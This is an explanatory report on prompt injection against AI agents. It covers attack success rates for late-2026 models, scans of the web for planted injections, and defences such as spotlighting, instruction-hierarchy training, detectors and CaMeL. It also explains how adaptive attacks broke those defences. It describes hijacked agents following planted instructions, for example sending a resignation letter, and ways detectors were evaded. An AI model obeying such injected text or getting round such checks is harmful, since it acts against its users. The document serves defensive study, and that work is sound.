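| The current facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter stopped most attacks on the goal, the type most like those in older benchmarks. It was much less effective against false statements about facts and figures, which look like ordinary evidence. A benchmark with only attacks on the goal would therefore have made the filter look far more complete than it was. Restricting the agent's tool calls barely helped, reducing the overall rate from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the harmful refund used a tool the task required.

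The models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and two older Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The older benchmarks would have the same weakness with newer models, though, because they leave out a kind of attack and so can't measure it.

Two other features of the experiment affect how well its rates apply to real use. Zhang and colleagues paired every attack with a task that would lead the agent to the targeted decision. A real attacker would not know the task, and many attempts would never reach such a decision. But every request in the experiment named the record or procedure that should settle the matter. When two of the models, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, explicitly resisted an attack, they cited that record or procedure about 99% of the time. An employee who just types "sort out this dispute" gives the agent less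 basis for resisting.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that the model recognised it. With no defence, GLM-5 explicitly resisted the planted text in 25.1% of the runs the researchers examined in detail. In another 61.5%, it showed no sign of engaging with the text, and may have ignored it for reasons that would not hold in a slightly different task.

### Results for the models of late 2026

Most of the recent figures are based on attacks collected by Gray Swan. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings, though it also runs private tests for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* repeats Gray Swan's December 2026 results from TechCrunch, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

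OpenAI and Anthropic had already published results using Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's results are in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's are in its card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI also runs a test with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result for another model in the GPT-6 family.

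| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 15 | Not given | iAfrica |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 15 | Not given | iAfrica |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 15 | Not given | Fakti.bg |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 15 | Not given | iAfrica |
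| Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 15 | On | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 15 | Not given | Schneier on Security |
| Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, July 2026 | Muse Spark | 16.5% | 15 | Not given | Schneier on Security |
| OpenAI's own attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Average per query | Not given | OpenAI |
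| OpenAI's own attacker | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Average per query | Not given | Cross |

The last two rates are 100% minus the share of attacks that OpenAI reports its models withstood. Anthropic has since followed Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models were close behind the two Gemini models in Gray Swan's December results.

Only results from the same test can safely be compared. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, both with Gray Swan's attacks and 15 attempts. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from contests in early 2026. Anthropic's card may have used a different selection or different model settings, and either could explain the gap. Because one model's rate can differ by seven percentage points between cards, the table doesn't show whether Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon is more resistant. Nemotron's rate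 is so much higher that the choice of attacks is unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparisons within a card are more reliable, and they show progress. On OpenAI's selection of attacks, the attack success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's card, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

The attacks in OpenAI's selection were months old when Astra came out, so their writers can't have tailored them to it. A skilled attacker working directly on Astra might succeed more often. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that attackers had begun using long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. An older set of attacks may contain few of these.

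OpenAI's own test has a different limitation. The company also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so a high score partly measures resistance to an attacker they have trained against. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the system after its models had come close to perfect scores on commonly used tests. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from its card for Astra for the same reason. Astra already withstands 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injection attacks, so OpenAI will also need to replace this test to measure further progress.

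A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose at random. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found a success rate of 0.00%. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

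PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Its benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one verified success would show that a model can fail. Ranking models by how often they fail would take more evidence.

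### Injections on the open web

A test rate is the chance that an attack works once launched. To find out how often people launch attacks, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The hard part was distinguishing real attacks from text about attacks, since many research papers and security blogs quote injected instructions in full.

Google narrowed the pages down in stages:

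1. Software searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model classified the purpose of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged in the surrounding text.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the remaining injections were pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. One prank told assistants to change their tone. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finished loading, presumably to waste their time and computing power.

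A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several told assistants to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published the percentage without the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Either would be a tiny share of the billions of pages in the archive. Counting these cases also doesn't measure how often an assistant read the text and obeyed it.

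The archive also leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or blocks automated collection. It contains no private emails, calendar invitations or shared documents, which an attacker could use to reach the office assistant. Because the first stage searched for familiar phrases, it would probably have missed an injection worded like EchoLeak's, which addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI.

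Forcepoint, a security company, published findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security, it also searched for familiar phrases, but it found attempts at financial fraud. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction for any agent that could make payments, and another was meant to direct money to a donation link. A third seemed designed to identify vulnerable AI systems. Several websites used the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. But neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. These examples don't show how common such pages are, and Forcepoint sells protection against such threats.

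### Few attacks, or few that anyone can see?

One explanation for these findings is that prompt injection is still mainly something researchers demonstrate. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak before the fix, and most of the multi-stage attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected were demonstrations. Criminals have had easier options. The LiteLLM and Nx malware, for example, stole credentials mostly with ordinary searches rather than a model.

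The other explanation is that low counts reflect where people have looked and what agents could do until recently. A hijacked assistant's actions look authorised in the logs, so a successful theft by email may go unnoticed. Google also argues that injection used to be difficult and offered little reward, because compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can now use their own agents to reduce the cost of an attack. Google expects attempts to grow in number and sophistication.

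Microsoft found 31 companies putting prompts in links to try to make assistants favour their businesses. These prompts take almost no effort to write, so they could be worth using even if they worked only occasionally. Criminals are likely to reach the same conclusion as more assistants become able to make payments, though the counts don't yet show this.

The first explanation fits the public web well up to February 2026. It is much weaker for email and shared documents, because a web archive can't show whether anyone is attacking through them. Even after a known theft, it can be hard to tell whether injection was involved, as the Cline case showed.

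Companies that run assistants are better placed to count injections, because their systems handle both the retrieved text and the tool calls that follow. They could report how many injections they detect per million emails and how many of those lead to an unauthorised action. These figures would miss injections that no detector recognised, so the companies would also need to trace a sample of unauthorised actions back to the text that caused them.

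## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injection

A developer can lower the attack success rate by changing how a model treats outside text, or by adding software that checks the text or the model's response to it. With either approach, the office assistant keeps all its powers, including reading a stranger's email and sending out the firm's contracts. The developer relies on the model or the check to stop the email from making the assistant send them.

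### Marking outside text

Some early defences needed no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three ways to mark outside text so that a model could recognise it. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding converts the text into a code, such as base64, that a capable model can still read. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey instructions in marked text.

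The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection that told the model to output a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked in 50% to 60% of cases. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

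Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because the other two methods worked better and were also easy to use. They also warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert their own delimiters. Datamarking has a less obvious weakness. Google's Gemini team tried a version that inserted a marker every eight characters, and concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. The markers seem to have garbled the attack more than they helped the model identify where the text came from.

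Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks tuned against the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Based on their description, they appear to have used delimiters, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

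### Training on structured inputs and preferences

In 2022, putting instructions and data in separate fields failed to stop injection because the model treated the contents of both alike. StruQ, a defence from 2024, also separates them in the model's input, but fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to follow only what is in the instruction part.

SecAlign reinforces this separation through preference optimisation. The developer pairs two answers to the same injected input, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's fixed attacks were originally reported to succeed against it 2% of the time.

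Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks against Meta-SecAlign and succeeded 96% of the time. They defeated StruQ in every case they tried, mostly with text that imitated a system prompt. Meta-SecAlign's training did slow the search for attacks. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 37 attempts against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, also exposed the weakness with a much simpler change. They rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand so that the harmful step came after several reasonable ones, but kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the injection the same. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks an agent's proposed tool calls. Both defences had evidently relied partly on how blunt the original attacks were.

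### Training a ranking of sources

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. System messages come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally text from tools, which includes emails and web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source *i*. The model works down the ranking:

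Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any response belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, the model can comply and still keep the PIN secret.

The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injection may not conflict with any other instruction. If neither the firm nor the employee has said anything about sending contracts to outsiders, an email that asks for this violates no higher-ranking instruction. In addition to this rule, OpenAI tells its models to treat text from tools as untrusted.

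IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks built around such conflicts. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains this design. The instructions are simple because a model might fail a complicated one because it could not do the task, not because it ranked the sources wrongly. A program checks the answers because a model acting as judge could make mistakes. A model could also score well by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

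Training then works as follows:

1. An attacker model without safeguards writes a message intended to make the model in training break the high-ranking instruction.
2. The attacker model tests the message on the model in training, receives the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. The final message goes into the slot, and the model in training produces several answers.
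4. The Python program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The attacker model always trains against the latest version of its target, so its attacks become harder to resist as the target improves.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way:

| Measure | Before | After |
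|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Score on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer resolved correctly | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The 100% score is for a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could revise their messages and earned bounties for success. After the model was trained, they still succeeded on about one task in nine, although they averaged 52 attempts per task, up from 33 before. They worked on IH-Challenge tasks, not the injection test, so their results do not directly contradict the 100% score.

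Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate kept rising during training. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, the trained attacker improved more slowly, and the success rate of human attackers fell to 7.1%.

### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI also trained an attacker to find injections that worked on its Atlas browser. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, the company describes a loop of attack and repair:

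1. The attacker model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as though it had read the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses this record to revise the injection, and may repeat the trial several times before settling on a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on its successes and failures.
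5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still work.

The attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI does not show them the agent's full reasoning.

In one demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, Atlas read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says its attacker could direct an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in human tests or outside reports. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users and used the attacks to improve safeguards outside the model.

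OpenAI did not publish an attack success rate from before or after the retraining, or say how many attacks it had found. The post is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses, but not of how much safer Atlas became. The closest figures come from OpenAI's internal injection test above, which includes attacks like the one in the demonstration, but they are for GPT-5 Mini. The following month, the security company Zenity reported to OpenAI that it had hijacked Atlas, though its researchers may have found the problem before the update.

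### Three kinds of detector

The most common detectors are classifiers, usually small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. If the classifier flags an email, the application can remove it or stop the task. This requires no change to the main model. But a classifier relies on wording, and an attack can be worded like a routine office instruction. One successful attack by Nasr and colleagues presented deleting a file as a step that company policy required when someone moved a meeting. A real company might have such a policy, so a classifier strict enough to block this attack would also block real procedures.

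A detector can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. Ye and colleagues built a probe that does this, and attacks succeeded far more often where it measured the most confusion about who was speaking. Activations therefore carry a useful signal, but a low reading does not prove that a text is safe. Taking a reading also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm lacks if it uses a model on another company's servers.

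MELON, a defence from 2025, tests whether an action depends on the user's request. It runs the agent normally and records the tool calls, then runs it again with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise those results. If the agent repeats one of the tool calls, the call probably came from the retrieved text, and MELON flags an injection. MELON can also flag an authorised action. If an employee says "do what Priya asks in her email", the agent might open Priya's ticket in both runs, which MELON would treat as an injection.

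Nasr and colleagues bypassed the MELON defence 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, using a search that used no information about how MELON worked. When they used full knowledge of MELON, they found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and they succeeded 95% of the time.

Some detectors depend on a secret, such as the key that DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel treats the text as an injection. Nasr and colleagues found attacks that redirected the main model but still let the detector's model repeat the key. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that attackers may not need much expertise. AI coding assistants read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that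 raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless text if attacks are rare. Let *b* be the share of texts that contain an injection, *s* the share of injections that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged texts that really contain an injection is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

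Suppose the office assistant and its copies read a million texts, of which one in 10,000 contains an injection. The detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged texts, or fewer than one in 100, contain an injection. Even if the developer could cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more attacks, only about one in 12 flagged texts would contain one.

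False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless texts and the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Actual rates can be much higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, ran several defences on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with three models. A classifier interfered with 61% to 65% of the tasks, and MELON with 14% to 24%.

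Employees lose work if every flag stops the task. If they have to decide what to do about each flag instead, they may soon approve warnings without reading them, since nearly all are false. The developer can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 defences. Ten were meant to stop injections and two to stop jailbreaks. Most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. (Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight injection defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.)

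All the attacks in the new study repeated the same cycle: propose some candidates, score them, keep the promising ones and use the results to propose better ones. The researchers carried out this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient methods used the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trained an attacker model on its own results.
- Search had a language model repeatedly rewrite earlier attempts, with another model scoring them.
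- People wrote and revised attacks themselves.

For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to break it. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and when it targeted a detector, it received the detector's confidence score.

The table shows results for the search on AgentDojo. "Fixed" means the benchmark's standard attack, and "adaptive" means the search. The last column gives the share of user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

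| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
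| Model Armor, Google's filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test that used only that attack would have made every defence look perfect. PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of user tasks completed. PromptGuard barely affected the user's tasks but stopped few attacks.

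In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defences might be running. Together, the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual succeeded in 75%.

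Single submissions failed far more often. On one task, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked against a Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another task, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Gemini 2.5 Flash used spotlighting. The competitors varied in skill and each comparison used one task, so this is weak evidence that spotlighting made the model easier to attack, but it does suggest that spotlighting gave little protection.

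These tests assume an attacker with plenty of time, computing power and feedback, much more than an outsider who sends one email to a firm has. Nasr and colleagues made this assumption because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker would need. They left out systems that plan their actions before reading outside text, since most of their attacks could not have worked on those.

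### How defenders responded

Some researchers have worked on both defences and attacks. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and then helped lead the study that broke it. Nasr is also an author of *IH-Challenge*, which may be why that defence was tested against both human attackers and a trained one. In 2026, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who had worked on StruQ and SecAlign, introduced SecOPD, a training method aimed at adaptive injections. Yang and colleagues compared SecOPD with their own defence. On a small Qwen model, SecOPD cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 36.4% to 4.6%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 63% to 27%.

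Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect a model against new ones, and that the attacks need to adapt during training. Yang and colleagues built a defence, CoDeL, that adapts the attacks in rounds. In each round, an attacker program searches for injections that still work, prioritising those whose harmful effect comes late. The defending model then trains on these injections and is rewarded both for resisting them and for making progress on the user's task.

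The researchers tested CoDeL on two benchmarks that adapt their injections to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against CoDeL, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign. But when the researchers stopped updating the defending model, the success rate of CoDeL's own attacker program rose from 27% to 66%, so a model that stops training may not stay resistant. All these tests used models with only seven or eight billion parameters.

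AgentSentry, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, builds on MELON's idea of rerunning the agent. After each tool result, it replays the agent's next step without carrying it out, varying whether the suspicious passages and the user's request are included. If an action disappears when only the passages are removed, AgentSentry treats the passages as the cause. It then deletes them and lets the task continue.

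With AgentSentry in place, none of 949 fixed attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested. It interfered with only 2% to 5% of harmless tasks but roughly doubled the time a task took. Its designers also wrote 36 attacks aimed at its mechanisms, of which 19 worked on an undefended agent and two worked with AgentSentry. The two that worked against AgentSentry presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, a kind of task tampering that other filters also miss. In a separate test of attacks that took effect over many steps, 11 of 96 succeeded.

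Both teams tested their own defences, and a test with 36 prepared attacks is much easier to pass than a search that makes hundreds of attempts per scenario. The results justify further testing by people who want the defences to fail.

### Raising the attacker's cost

An outsider who attacks the office assistant by email may have to send every failed attempt to the firm, where someone could notice, so a defence that forces more attempts is useful. After IH-Challenge training, the success rate per human attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors worthwhile against unsophisticated attackers, who account for most of the attacks researchers have found on the public web.

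These defences help less against an attacker who practises in private on the same assistant, because extra attempts then take only time and computing power. A developer can retrain the model once the attack becomes known, but that does not help the firms the attack has already reached.

Training and detectors only change the odds that a particular injection will work, whereas a parameterised database query prevents a username from being run as a command however many usernames an attacker tries. The fictional firm should use a well-trained model, and a filter if its false alarms are tolerable, but it should set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that some injections will get past both.

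## System designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A developer can also assume that outside text will sometimes fool the model, and write the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't do much harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it holds however persuasive the text is.

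These designs make an agent less capable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences rely on current language models. They ask instead which useful tasks a restricted agent can still do.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an assistant with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them and stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`.

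Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the employee reads the summary.

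The privileged model handles only the names. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the only model that reads the order cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may see output the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

He also called his proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. The summary can still deceive the employee, for example by persuading them to paste data into an attacker's website. Any text the employee copies into the chat box also counts as trusted, wherever it came from.

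Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out that an attacker can also change a value in the plan without changing the plan's steps. If an employee asks the assistant to send a file to an address in a meeting note, for example, the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction in the note can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the file there.

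### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

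Suppose an employee of the fictional firm types: "Send the price list to Dana. Her address is in Tuesday's meeting note." The program might look like this:

```
note = read_file("Tuesday meeting note")
address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's email address", note)
prices = read_file("price list")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=prices)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before anything opens the note. As the interpreter runs them, it attaches labels, called capabilities in CaMeL, that record each value's origin and who may read it. The note is a shared file that guests can edit, so its label marks it as untrusted. The address inherits that label because the quarantined model took it from the note. The price list comes from the firm, and its label lets staff and approved customers read it.

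Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the firm's policy for sending mail. Suppose the policy allows an email if the recipient is known and allowed to read the attachment, and otherwise refers the decision to the employee. If Dana is an approved customer, the email goes out without the employee having to decide.

A hostile guest who edits the note before the employee makes the request could try several changes:

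| Change to the note | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to send the supplier contracts as well | Nothing happens, because no line of the program opens the contracts |
| The guest's own address in place of Dana's | The interpreter holds the email and asks the employee |
| Another approved customer's address in place of Dana's | The price list goes to the wrong customer |
| No address at all | The task fails |

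The guest can't add an action but can still influence the values that existing actions use. If the employee had asked the assistant to send Dana a summary of the note, the guest could also have changed the contents of that summary.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, identifies two further gaps in CaMeL. One is the side channel, through which an attacker learns something from behaviour that nobody treats as output. For example, if a program opens a web page only when a contract mentions a certain competitor, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the contract mentions that competitor. The other is a harmful combination of permitted steps. For example, one rule might let the assistant copy contracts into a project folder, and another might let it share that folder with guests, who could then read the contracts.

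The design also helps protect privacy. Finding an address in a note is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the employee's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then receives the employee's request but not the firm's documents.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an approach to computer security that dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label in information-flow control. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists who may read it.

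When software computes a value *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, the labels combine:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists, so a summary of the price list and a supplier contract can go only to someone who may read both documents.

Once a stranger's email enters an ordinary agent's context window, it could affect everything the model writes afterwards, so under these rules the software has to mark all later output as untrusted. A strict policy would then block every sensitive action for the rest of the session. This is a second reason to keep outside text away from the planning model, as CaMeL does.

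*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a system that also tracks labels while the agent works and hides selected information from the planning model. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with agents that offer no guarantees.

### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, which include Willison's and the approach behind CaMeL:

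- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. It can't do anything the developer left off the list, or use one result to decide what to do next.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. It can't change course because of what it finds, even when an honest document gives it a good reason to.
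- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which another component combines with the rest. This rules out tasks that depend on comparing the full text of several documents.
- **Two models.** The privileged model directs the work through named variables while the quarantined model reads their contents. The planner can't adjust its plan to contents it never receives.
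- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data. The user loses tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance.
- **Context minimisation.** The software turns the user's request into something like a database query and then removes the original wording, so that a malicious user can't influence how the model presents the results. The reply may miss details of the request that didn't fit into the query.

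The choice of pattern matters even for a simple job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds tax documents on a computer and moves them to a folder. If the assistant commits in advance to using only the search and move commands, an injected instruction can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and outputs only whether that file concerns tax. An instruction injected in one file can then cause that file to be moved to the wrong folder but can't affect the other files.

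### Progent's permissions

A developer who adopts CaMeL has to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checker between an existing agent and its tools. The checker has a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might allow emails only to addresses at the firm.

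Different tasks need different rules, so a language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. By then the model may have read an attacker's text, so Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to examine each proposal. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

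A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may allow the same calls or fewer. Any change that would allow a new call needs a person's approval, given either at the time or beforehand through settings.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, which the agent should post to the user's Slack account. Reading more mail and posting to Slack are new permissions, so the change needs approval.
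3. The agent learns the user's name on Slack. The policy now allows posts only to that name, which is a restriction and takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the call even if the agent obeys. If the attacker also fools the model that writes the policy, the solver will detect the added permission.

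In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But in these runs, the researchers approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee stopped nothing. The low rates came from a language model writing sensible policies against standard attacks. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer had few updates to approve.

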